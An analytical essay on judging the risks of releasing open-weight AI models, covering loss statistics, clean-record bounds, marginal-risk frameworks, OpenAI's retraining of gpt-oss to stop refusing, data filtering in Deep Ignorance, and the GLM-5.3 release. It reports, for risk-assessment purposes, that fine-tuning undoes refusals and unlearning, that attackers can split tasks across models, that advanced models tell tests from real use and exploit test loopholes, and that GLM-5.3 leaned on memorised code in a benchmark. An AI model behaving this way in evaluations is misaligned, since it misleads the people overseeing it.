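|---|---|---|
| $1 million to $10 million | 82.3% | 16% |
| $10 million to $100 million | 15.0% | 30% |
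| $100 million to $1 billion | 2.7% | 54% |

The top band contains fewer than 3 percent of the events but accounts for more than half of the expected loss. Someone who has seen 25 events has an even chance of having seen none from that band. The average loss per event is about $14 million, but without the top band it is about $7 million, so half of such observers would have records that typically understate the average by half.

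Because of the same imbalance, a precaution that prevents half of all losses below $100 million, and none above, would stop nearly half of the incidents but cut the expected loss by only 23 percent. It could still appear very effective for years, because the larger losses are rare.

The ceiling on losses matters even more. If it is $10 billion instead of $1 billion, the average loss doubles to about $28 million, even though only about one event in 200 causes a loss above $1 billion. Nobody can determine that ceiling from a list of past events, as the Yahoo breach showed.

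With b at 1.24, as in the French data, each band instead adds only 0.58 times as much expected loss as the one below. The bottom band then accounts for 52 percent of the total and the top band for 17 percent, so preventing ordinary incidents would be the better use of a limited budget. The best use of the budget therefore depends on whether b is above or below 1, and for financial losses the measurements are inconclusive.

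### Doubts about the heavy tail

The calculation above uses Henderson and colleagues' exponent for victims as if it applied to dollars. They did find a connection between the two, since all four events in their data known to have cost about $1 billion or more were among the ten with the most victims. But the connection was loose. The CrowdStrike outage was the costliest of the four but ranked third by number of victims, and the attack on CDK Global, a supplier of software to car dealers, ranked seventh.

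If the cost per victim falls as events grow, losses in dollars have a lighter tail than victim counts. For example, if ten times as many victims means only five times the loss, an exponent of 0.74 for victims becomes 0.74 ÷ log₁₀ 5, or about 1.06, for dollars. That is above 1, so the expected loss is finite. Some decline in cost per victim seems likely, because Eling and colleagues found lighter tails for money than for records, and Henderson and colleagues cite research in which the loss per record declined in larger breaches. But a very large event could cost more per victim if everyone needs the same experts at once.

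Estimates for the very largest events are much less certain than one might assume from the exponent. Henderson and colleagues valued the MOVEit data theft at $2 billion, after rounding up, and estimated that a loss 100 times as large, $200 billion, would occur about every 206 years, or with roughly a 5 percent chance per decade. To measure the uncertainty, they repeated the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of their data. The results had a standard deviation of 621 years, three times the average.

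Since a return period can't be negative, a spread that wide means some resamples gave enormous values and pulled the average up. Most probably gave less than 206 years. The paper's starting estimate is one MOVEit-sized event every 4.2 years. Multiplying that by 5.5 for each of two tenfold increases in size gives about 127 years. Neither number is as reliable for planning as the interval between floods on a well-measured river.

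The fit implies that events ten times the size of MOVEit should happen about once in 28 years, but the historical record contains more of them. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) lists 24 cyber catastrophes since 1998, and nine of them cost at least ten times the $1 billion listed for MOVEit. Henderson and colleagues reply that 82 percent of the losses on the list date from 1998 to 2004. When they count only events since 2005 and compare them with CrowdStrike's $1.7 billion loss instead, only one is ten times larger. That agrees with the fit, but they chose the period and the comparison after seeing the mismatch.

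Johansmeyer's figures are weak, as he admits, because he had to use whatever estimates were public, many of them from popular articles listing the worst computer viruses. For ten of the 24 events, he found either a single estimate or several identical ones. His work still helps correct impressions from the news. An earlier count of his, in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Cyber Attacks in Perspective*, put the total cost of 21 catastrophes at up to $310.4 billion, an average of about $15 billion each. NotPetya, which the White House called the costliest cyberattack in history, cost $11.9 billion after adjusting for inflation, which is below that average. In 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London published a scenario in which an attack on the financial system costs $3.5 trillion over five years, more than ten times the total for all 21 catastrophes.

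Other curves, such as the lognormal, fit the data about as well as a power law. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. It can look like a power law over a limited range, but the probability of very large losses falls faster, and the mean is always finite. Henderson and colleagues found that the lognormal fit very slightly better on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. They used the power law because they wanted a worst case.

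The choice of curve makes little difference within the range of past events but a large difference beyond it. Shevchenko and colleagues fitted a lognormal curve to their loss data, and on that curve losses above $100 billion are about 260 times rarer than losses above $1 billion. On a power law with b at 0.74, they are about 30 times rarer. Two reasonable curves can therefore give estimates that differ by a factor of nearly nine for the events that matter most, and there are too few such events to decide between them.

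People's reactions may also limit the worst events. Henderson and colleagues point out that as news of NotPetya spread, unaffected companies switched off their computers to avoid infection. They compare this to the COVID-19 pandemic, when models that ignored people's growing caution often predicted too many infections. A curve fitted to small events leaves out reactions that only a large event would provoke. This is a good reason to expect fewer extreme losses than the power law implies, but only if people notice the attack while there is still time to act. Freund, for example, found the XZ backdoor only because he was curious about a half-second delay.

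Finally, these studies all cover cyber losses in general, and none separates incidents that involved openly released code or models from the rest, so nobody has measured b for open releases. The general figures are probably a fair guide to losses from faults, because a shared component can hurt many organisations whether or not its source is public. They are a much poorer guide to losses from misuse of AI models, because the data end in 2024 or earlier, before AI models became very good at finding software flaws, and the databases don't cover harms outside computing, such as help with making a biological weapon.

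### What a clean record proves

Developers who doubt this may prefer to look at their own field's record. If there have been 1,000 releases of some kind and none has led to a disaster, that is some evidence of safety, and statisticians have a simple way to work out how much.

Painsky (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*, gives the derivation. Let p be the chance that a release leads to disaster. If the releases are independent and p is the same for each, the chance of n releases without a disaster is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which so clean a record would have only a 5 percent chance:

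(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 releases without a disaster, the upper bound on the chance of one is 3/1,000, or 0.3 percent, per release. If a disaster would cost $10 billion, the expected loss from each release could be as high as $30 million (0.003 × $10 billion). Few releases bring benefits that large, so 1,000 releases without a disaster are not enough to show whether the average release does more good than harm.

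Bringing the bound down to $1 million per release would require 30,000 releases without a disaster, or 300,000 if the disaster would cost $100 billion. The record also can't show how large a disaster would be, because it doesn't include one. That figure has to come from another source, and the heavy tails described above make typical incidents an unreliable basis for estimating it.

The real risk may be far lower than the upper bound. In the eighteenth century, Laplace proposed a rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. After n clean releases, the rule gives 1/(n + 2), which for 1,000 releases is about 0.1 percent, for an expected loss of about $10 million. But it treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand, which is a strange assumption for a text editor. A developer with good independent reasons to put the risk at one in a billion can keep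 that view, but the support has to come from those reasons, because 1,000 clean releases would be very likely even if the risk were one in 100,000.

Doctors have long faced the same problem with side effects that haven't appeared in a trial. In *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026) cite a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed that seeing no events does not show that the risk is zero. Painsky gives the example of a report on cancer in New Zealand, which recorded 58 new cases in a year among Maori women and girls under 30. Those cases covered 37 of the 75 types of cancer in the study, but this does not show that the group can't get the other 38.

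Software has likewise had some kinds of disaster and not others. The simplest way to bound the chances of k kinds at once is to replace 3/n with ln(k/0.05)/n. For 75 kinds and 1,000 releases, the bound for each kind that hasn't happened rises from 0.3 to about 0.7 percent. This method requires knowing how many kinds there are. Painsky derives a bound that doesn't, but no formula can make up for the lack of data on disasters that haven't happened.

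### Why a new kind of release falls outside the record

Software releases fit none of the 3/n rule's assumptions well. For example, releases are often not independent. If the 1,000 releases are all modified versions of 20 original models, they may share the same dangerous abilities and gaps in their safeguards. In the worst case, they amount to only 20 independent trials. The upper bound is then about 14 percent, and the possible expected loss is $1.4 billion per original model.

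Disasters can also happen years after a release. The log4j flaw was in public code for more than eight years before anyone reported it. Suppose only a tenth of the disasters that a set of releases will eventually cause happen within the first year. A thousand year-old releases without a disaster then provide no more evidence than 100 releases whose effects are all known, and the upper bound on the disaster rate is 3 percent instead of 0.3 percent. Since developers release far more models now than they did a few years ago, a large share of any record of model releases is recent.

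The assumption most likely to fail is that every release has the same p. Colombi and colleagues' method relies on this assumption, treating each outcome's probability as the same for every sampled unit. In *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021) warn similarly that estimates from historical financial losses reflect past conditions while the environment keeps changing.

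Suppose the 1,000 releases are language models, and 990 of them were too weak to break into a well-defended company network, however hard their users tried. Their clean record on that kind of attack shows only that they couldn't do it. The relevant sample is the other ten, and if all ten are clean, the upper bound on the risk is about 26 percent. For the first model that can do it, there are no relevant earlier releases, so the record sets no upper bound.

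The ordinary dangers of a new kind of model, such as bugs that delete files, are probably much the same as before, so the record of past harms applies to them. The model's new ability has no such record, so evidence about it has to come from studying the model itself and the people likely to use it. A developer who wants to act on that evidence needs it before the release.

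## Testing a model for its worst uses before release

A developer can get some evidence about a new ability by trying to misuse the model before anyone else does. The results show what the model can do, but judging the risk of releasing it also requires knowing what people could already do without it.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) describes an early policy brief that urged people to judge open models this way, against closed models or older technologies. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into six steps:

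1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Find out how much of this harm people can do without open models.
3. Find out what defences already exist.
4. Measure what the open model adds, given those defences.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

Kapoor and colleagues tried the steps on two kinds of misuse, one of which was making fake sexual images of real people. People had long been able to make these with Photoshop, and users of a single Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 such images of women. But people could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person, and anyone with a laptop could then use the fine-tuned model. They concluded that open models added considerable risk and that good defences were hard to find.

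The other was searching software for flaws automatically. They judged its marginal risk low because attackers had used automated tools for years and defenders could use the new models too. They assumed defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them. In 2026 defenders did get the best tool first, through Project Glasswing, but maintainers couldn't keep up with its findings, so their judgement, which was reasonable in early 2024, needs redoing.

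Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. For example, some researchers had shown that language models could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but the same information was on the internet. Two studies that compared the two sources found that the models did not significantly improve access to the information. Those studies tested models from 2024 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about current models.

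The US government took up the same idea. A 2023 presidential order required the Department of Commerce to report on the benefits and risks of open models, and the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the report in 2024. The NTIA weighed the marginal risks and benefits of open weights, found too little evidence to justify restricting them at that time, and recommended that the government keep collecting evidence. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), governments recognise that restricting a release is one of the strongest safeguards available, but have no clear procedure for deciding when to do it.

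How much risk a model adds depends on the baseline it is compared with. It might add a great deal to what a web search offers, a little to what other open models offer, and nothing to what a hosted model offers someone who can get round its safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their steps for assessing risk don't weigh it against the benefits of release and can't cover a risk nobody has thought of.

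### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Developers of open models used to report mainly how often a model refused harmful requests. Refusal rates are little help in judging the risks of a model that attackers can retrain. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, five of its researchers therefore retrained it themselves. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call this malicious fine-tuning. They trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing, and then trained versions of it to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. They published only a general description of the training and kept the retrained weights private.

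The assumed attacker has technical expertise, can collect specialised data, and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. This makes the test demanding, since few criminals have such resources. It is still sensible for a release that nobody can undo, because one capable group could retrain the model and share the result with everyone else.

Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained model with three leading open models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's own hosted model o3. For biology they used a version of o3 that didn't refuse, to represent what an attacker might get by evading its safeguards. OpenAI had placed o3 below its safety policy's "High" level of ability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat.

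| Test | Retrained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten practical knowledge in biology | 1 point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference |
| Explaining why an experiment failed | Lower | Clearly higher |
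| Four outside biology tests, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional-level hacking exercises | Lower | Not compared |
| Simulated networks, without hints | Both scored zero | Not compared |

The long-answer test shows why refusal rates are a poor guide to what a model can do after retraining. The released model scored about zero because it refused to answer, while human experts scored about 20 percent. After retraining, the same model outscored the experts. It still fell short of the 54 percent expert benchmark for finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for that skill.

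In hacking, the extra training made little difference. The original model had never refused these exercises, so there were no refusals to remove. It mostly failed for ordinary reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon. The researchers tried several other ways to improve its performance, but none raised its score by more than four percentage points.

### From the scores to the release

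According to Wallace and colleagues, these results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. The retrained model was generally no better than o3, which OpenAI already considered acceptable, and on most biology tests at least one existing open model matched or nearly matched the unmodified gpt-oss. The researchers concluded that the release might slightly increase biological risk but would not greatly advance what was possible.

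The comparison with rival open models probably overstated gpt-oss's lead, because the researchers didn't retrain the rivals, which would presumably have raised their scores. The comparison with o3 is less reassuring than it looks, because o3 was a hosted model that OpenAI could monitor and withdraw. Less than three weeks earlier, OpenAI had also decided to treat another hosted product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Models near that level were therefore already in use, though with safeguards that can't be maintained once a model is downloaded.

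OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome, since it wanted to release the model. But it worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, on four of the biology tests, and the researchers listed many weaknesses in their own work. Most of the tests used harmless tasks that resemble steps in an attack, and some results had margins of error several points wide. On the evidence it had, OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss added little seems reasonable for biology, but the study didn't measure what the model added beyond other open models for hacking.

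Even perfectly accurate test scores wouldn't give the probability of a disaster. Suppose 100 people are trying to start an epidemic, and each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of succeeding in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 1 percent. If a model doubles each person's chance, the total rises to about 2 percent, and if an epidemic would cost $1 trillion, the release adds about $10 billion a year in expected losses. But nobody knows whether a model that scores five points higher on a laboratory test doubles an attacker's chance, raises it by a hundredth, or leaves it unchanged. Estimating the risk also requires the number of attackers and the size of the loss, which the test doesn't measure.

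### Safeguards meant to survive release

If testing shows that a model has dangerous knowledge, the developer can try to make it safer before release, but it is hard to find a change that attackers can't reverse. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning a model on a few harmful examples can undo its training to refuse. They also report that researchers have defeated methods for making a model "forget" dangerous knowledge by fine-tuning the model afterward on as few as ten unrelated examples, so these methods seem to hide the knowledge without removing it.

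O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to prevent models from learning about biological threats in the first place. They removed related documents from the training data, then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. A keyword search flagged documents, and in some versions a small AI model then chose which ones to remove. The strictest version dropped about 8 percent of the documents in the main training set. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training.

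The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge, and on one form of the biology test they did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant scientific text. The models still resisted after 10,000 training steps, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly disabled the other safeguards the researchers tested, but filtering remained effective. This matters for companies that want to adapt an open model without making it dangerous.

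However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone supplied, for example by connecting the model to a search engine. A method called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics, helped prevent this. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the information with a search engine may not need the model much. That is only partly reassuring, because Wallace and colleagues found that most of gpt-oss's improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from better use of web browsing.

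The attacks on the filtered models were also cheap, taking about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which might cost $100 to rent for that long. The attacker in OpenAI's study could spend at least 10,000 times as much. The filtered models had about a seventeenth as many parameters as the larger gpt-oss, and a bigger model might infer some of the information the filter removed. The tests measured factual knowledge, which is only one of the things an attacker would need.

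Filtering also has to be thorough. OpenAI removed hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of some other biological data. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved, and found no clear difference in biology scores. A model can probably learn nearly as much from half the texts on a subject as from all of them.

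Filtering training data suits biology better than hacking. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still have a useful general model, but a model that can't recognise a flaw in a program is a poor programming assistant. Even in biology, some vaccine researchers need the missing knowledge, and although they can give the model the relevant papers themselves, an attacker can do the same.

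### Deciding which attackers to test for

A test result means little unless the tester says what kind of attacker they have in mind. A model that is useless to a professional virologist might greatly help a second-year student, or the student might lack the laboratory skills to use its advice. Zhang, whose paper began as a master's project at Tsinghua University, found that developers are often vague about the attackers they assume. He proposes describing each one by six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure such as equipment, money, and time.

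He wants developers to write the description down before testing, much as medical researchers register their plans before a trial. Otherwise a company that gets a worrying result could decide that only an implausibly skilled attacker could have produced it. A fixed description also makes results comparable. If one developer tests with a novice who has a weekend and another with a trained team that has a year, nobody can tell from their scores which model is more dangerous.

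Tse and colleagues use a simpler scale of four groups: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and well-resourced actors with means comparable to an AI company's. They stress that the groups affect each other. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, and an ordinary user then only has to download it. A test in which novices try and fail to remove the safeguards is therefore falsely reassuring, because one expert can remove them for everyone.

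Neither scheme covers how many attackers of each kind exist, which matters just as much for estimating the risk. But they make it harder for a developer to overlook a whole group of them, and they take little time to use.

### Imagining the disaster first

Tests also have to cover the right harms. OpenAI tracks three areas under its policy (biology, cybersecurity and AI systems that improve themselves), and in the gpt-oss study it retrained the model for the first two. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should treat conventional terrorist attacks as seriously as chemical, biological and nuclear ones, and hire people who understand them. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that propaganda and recruitment will be among the most important terrorist uses of AI, with a "cumulative rather than revolutionary" effect. If so, the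 most common harms may come from abilities that no developer would consider alarming. The two areas OpenAI chose still make sense for studying tail risks, since an epidemic could kill far more people than a bomb.

One way to look for overlooked dangers is a pre-mortem, in which people assume that a project has already failed and ask how it happened. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026) applies this method to an attack using AI in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. The paper, co-written by Stephen Casper of *Deep Ignorance*, examines which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to such an attack. It describes two hypothetical scenarios and makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first attack may occur.

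These nine predictions are better than a vague warning because events can prove them wrong, but the attack they concern may be years away. Even if it happens, they will provide much less evidence than predictions about nine separate events would, since one lucky guess about the attacker could make several of them come true. Until then, they are mainly useful to developers, who can check whether they are making any of the mistakes described.

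*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that catastrophic risk from AI is hard to estimate mainly because analysts haven't listed the catastrophes that need probabilities. It attributes this partly to a habit of inferring future risks only from past ones, and proposes generating and refining catastrophe scenarios systematically. That would help in cases like the voice tool, where the programmer thought of only ten of the 300 routes to disaster.

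Scenarios can also mislead. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020) criticises policymakers for using fictional scenarios to predict the effects of new technology. A detailed story feels more likely than a bare statement, although added details can only lower its probability. "An attacker uses an open model to cause a blackout" is at least as probable as the same story with a named group, a particular city and a week in January. Scenarios are therefore best used to choose what to test, and a developer should estimate probabilities another way if it can.

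### When to test again

A developer that has tested one version of a model may be tempted to assume that the next is equally safe. The framework by Tse and colleagues, from November 2026, says that developers should re-test the affected parts after any material change in:

- the training data
- the methods used after the main training
- the model's architecture
- its ability to use tools or act as an agent
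- the way the developer releases it.

The last item matters because a model can be acceptable as a hosted service but not as a download. The framework therefore recommends stricter limits for open models, and recommends that developers judge each model by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of its weights. Z.AI, which helped write the framework, had outside security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights.

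These triggers work best for changes the developer makes. If a stranger gives a downloaded model a powerful new set of tools, the developer may never hear of it. Even if the developer learns of the change, re-tests the model and finds it too dangerous, the framework can only recommend that others, such as the sites that host copies, respond. The result may still help defenders prepare and can inform the decision about the next model.

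### What a test before release can't see

In testimony quoted by Zhang, the machine learning professor David Krueger told Canada's parliament in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous, but "cannot show that it is safe." In the same month, Anthropic said that, despite extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction. If testers try to misuse a model and fail, that shows only that those testers didn't succeed with the methods they used.

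Later attackers may have better training data than the testers did. Wallace and colleagues had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software to train on, but a government hacking unit may have plenty. Testers also can't check every modified version of a model. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of open models already exist, that new ones keep appearing, and that testing how each responds to tampering takes a lot of computing.

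The software around a model also improves. In the gpt-oss tests, the model had a web browser and a command line, but other researchers had already done better on hacking tasks with software that divides the work among several AI agents. People can add such software to an old model without changing its weights, so a model that couldn't organise its work well enough to complete an attack at release may later be able to.

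Falling costs have a similar effect, because an attacker who can afford more attempts will succeed more often. Wallace and colleagues fitted this formula to the share of hacking exercises that gpt-oss solved at least once in k attempts:

share solved = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α measures how much repeated attempts help. The attempts are independent if α is 1, but at lower values the model tends to fail the same exercises again for the same reasons. To solve 75 percent of the professional exercises, gpt-oss would need an estimated 367 attempts at each.

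If p were 20 percent, to take an illustrative figure, independent attempts would reach 75 percent in about six tries, so needing 367 would mean that α is only about 0.31. Reaching 90 percent would then take about 1,900 attempts, roughly five times as many. If the price of running the model fell to a fifth, an attacker could reach 90 percent for what 75 percent had cost, with no change to the model. Wallace and colleagues note that hundreds of attempts may be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but would probably give away an intruder on a live system.

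Attackers can combine models too. Someone might use a powerful hosted model for the harmless-looking parts of a job and a weaker open model for the part the hosted one refuses. Each model could pass its own test because neither does the whole job. Testers can try the open model alongside the hosted models available at the time, but not alongside those released later.

Finally, a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A model that performs worse or more cautiously during a test will seem safer than it is. Retraining a model to score as high as possible probably reduces this problem, because the training rewards the model for showing what it can do, but nobody can be sure the problem is gone. A model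 can also seem more capable than it is if it finds the answers online, so the OpenAI researchers blocked websites that contained solutions to their hacking exercises.

Most of these gaps make a released model more dangerous than it appeared in testing. A developer should therefore leave a margin between the test result and the level of danger it considers unacceptable, and a wider margin if it expects people to keep using the model for years.

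### How small additions accumulate

Even if each release adds little marginal risk, the increases can add up over many releases. Suppose the best open model scores 40 on a test of some dangerous skill, experts score 65, and every developer follows the rule that a new model may score at most 3 points above the best one already available. If each release gains the full 3 points, the first scores 43, the second 46, and the ninth 67, which is above the experts' score, even though every developer followed the rule and could truthfully say that its model added little.

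This happens because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Wallace and colleagues warn in their own study that a series of open releases could reach a high level of danger without any obvious jump. A later developer could include gpt-oss's results in its baseline, even on the biology test where gpt-oss clearly beat its open rivals.

Comparing open models with hosted ones doesn't solve the problem, because hosted models also improve. A rule that an open model must be no more capable than the best hosted one would rarely block a release, since AISI estimates that the best open models trail hosted ones by only months in cyber skills. The rule would also leave out the monitoring and account bans that restrain users of the hosted model.

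More capable models do not necessarily increase total risk, since defences can improve too. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and defenders can use each new open model themselves. Comparing two models' scores cannot show whether these defences are keeping pace, because the scores don't measure anything outside the models.

Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute risk alongside marginal risk, and Tse and colleagues say developers should periodically review how much abilities have risen over a series of releases. In the example, a fixed limit of 60 would have stopped the seventh model, which scored 61. Its developer might fairly have complained that six earlier models had been allowed the same three-point increase. The limit would also have had to apply to every developer, because once one has released a model that scores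 61, withholding another with the same score and abilities prevents very little harm.

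## GLM-5.3, a release whose effects were predicted in advance

Z.AI released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, in August 2026. Before its weights became public, a government institute had measured how quickly open models were catching up, and several people had written down what they expected if such models became very good at hacking. These records allow a fairer test of foresight than usual, because people often argue about whether a release was dangerous only after something has gone wrong, when it is easy to believe they saw it coming.

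### How soon such a model would arrive

Z.AI released the previous version, GLM-5.2, on 16 June. AISI relied mainly on that model when it estimated that the best open models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones in cyber skills. On short hacking tasks, AISI found it about as good as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a long simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. The lag had narrowed since 2025, when it was 6 to 10 months for most of the year.

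The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, got a similar result. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's cyber skills level with those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. A British institute using its own tests largely agreed, which makes it less likely that CAISI's result was biased by the US government's interest in keeping American companies ahead of Chinese ones.

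Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the model behind Project Glasswing, on 7 April. If open models stayed 4 to 7 months behind, one of similar strength would appear between early August and early November. AISI did not make that forecast itself. It considered Mythos one of the largest jumps in cyber skill it had seen, and cautioned that results from earlier models couldn't show whether open developers would match it.

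### What people expected to happen

*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) collects several warnings from the week of the Mythos announcement. Anthropic wrote on 7 April that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people not committed to using them safely, and that the fallout "could be severe". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought a model like Mythos would give attackers unknown flaws in nearly all software, causing "chaos". On 10 April Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states.

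Anthropic has a commercial interest here, because a warning about its model's power also advertises the model, and cheap open models compete with the ones it sells. Wiblin's organisation encourages people to work on risks from AI, so he has a public position to defend.

So does Nathan Lambert, who has long argued for open models in his newsletter, Interconnects. His April article, *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, was much calmer. He guessed that a model of Mythos's size might need around 100 high-end graphics processors, at about $10,000 a day, so far fewer people could run it than could download it. He thought it would strengthen the best attackers without "handing a nuke to every teenager". But he said he didn't know how much special expertise had gone into Mythos or how badly protected the world's software was, and he allowed that hacking might be the skill that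 makes some releases morally doubtful.

Other forecasts were more specific. On 28 April, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) said that attackers would probably exploit more known but unpatched flaws over the following months. In June, after GLM-5.2 came out, *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) reported security researchers' fears that advanced hacking was becoming much cheaper. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expected criminals to run such models privately and supervise teams of hacking agents through each stage of a break-in.

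OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on 17 August that open models with cyber skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.AI had announced GLM-5.3 by then but had not yet released the weights. OpenAI, like Anthropic, sells models that compete with Z.AI's.

### Two weeks of safety review

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for about two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company planned to use the delay to test and strengthen its controls, and that it gave selected security partners early access.

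It is much less clear what the review achieved. Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, lists scores on 16 benchmarks but doesn't describe what the partners tested, what they found or what Z.AI changed as a result. The company did describe some trials at the launch. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), which uses Z.AI's older name, reports that researchers from two universities and several Chinese security companies had used the model to find 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects. These results are good evidence of the model's skill, but they don't show how hard the model is to misuse.

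Two weeks is also very little time for anyone to prepare, given how far behind maintainers already were with Anthropic's reports.

Z.AI admits in the model card that GLM-5.3's cyber skills "developed faster than we expected". It made GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2, entirely through further training. Z.AI had deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, but the model also became much better at exploiting them. Z.AI designed the training and could run any test it liked, so if it was surprised, outsiders had little chance of predicting the result precisely.

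The earlier tests of GLM-5.2 understated what an attacker with ample resources might get out of it. AISI and CAISI tested the model more or less as Z.AI had released it, but its weights had been public since June, so another group with enough skill and computing power could have given it similar training. OpenAI had tried to avoid this problem with gpt-oss by retraining the model before releasing it.

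Z.AI had a strong reason not to wait longer. According to CAISI, its revenue in 2025 was $105 million and its market value in July 2026 was about $65 billion, more than 600 times its revenue. Investors who pay that price expect very fast growth, and a long delay to a flagship product would worry them.

### What testers found afterwards

ExploitBench is a set of 41 tasks in which a model tries to exploit known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model earns part of the score for causing a crash and the full score for running code of its choice. Three organisations have published average scores for both GLM models:

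| Tester | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Z.AI | 24% | 54% |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | 21% | 52% |
| CAISI | 21% | About 61% |

CAISI's figure for GLM-5.3 is higher partly because it counted the best of three attempts at each task. Z.AI wants customers and the two institutes work for governments, so the agreement among the three makes it unlikely that Z.AI's score was just marketing. In July CAISI had scored Mythos Preview, the model behind the April warnings, at 57 percent, but by August Anthropic's newer Fable 5 scored 78 percent in Z.AI's comparison.

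*中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), from the news site 日本時事新聞, describes how the Japanese institute had to correct itself twice. On 2 October the institute reported, based on GLM-5.2, that the ability to write advanced exploits had spread to open models only to a limited extent. In its first test of GLM-5.3, the model scored just 0.61 points out of 16, well below GLM-5.2. The testers checked the logs and found that GLM-5.3 had never submitted anything for scoring in 32 of the 41 tasks. After they changed the settings, it scored 8.34. It reached the highest level on 8 tasks, compared with none for GLM-5.2 and one for Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model.

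If the testers had stopped after the first run, the institute might have published a falsely reassuring result. Even the 8.34 result doesn't show that GLM-5.3 can take over a real Chrome browser, because the testers ran V8 without the browser's other protections. The flaws were also already public, so the model may have seen solutions during training.

Memorization is a more general problem with these tests. The security firm Irregular also tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that memorized code contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that has memorized the original code can spot what the testers changed, but this won't help it find flaws that were already in the original.

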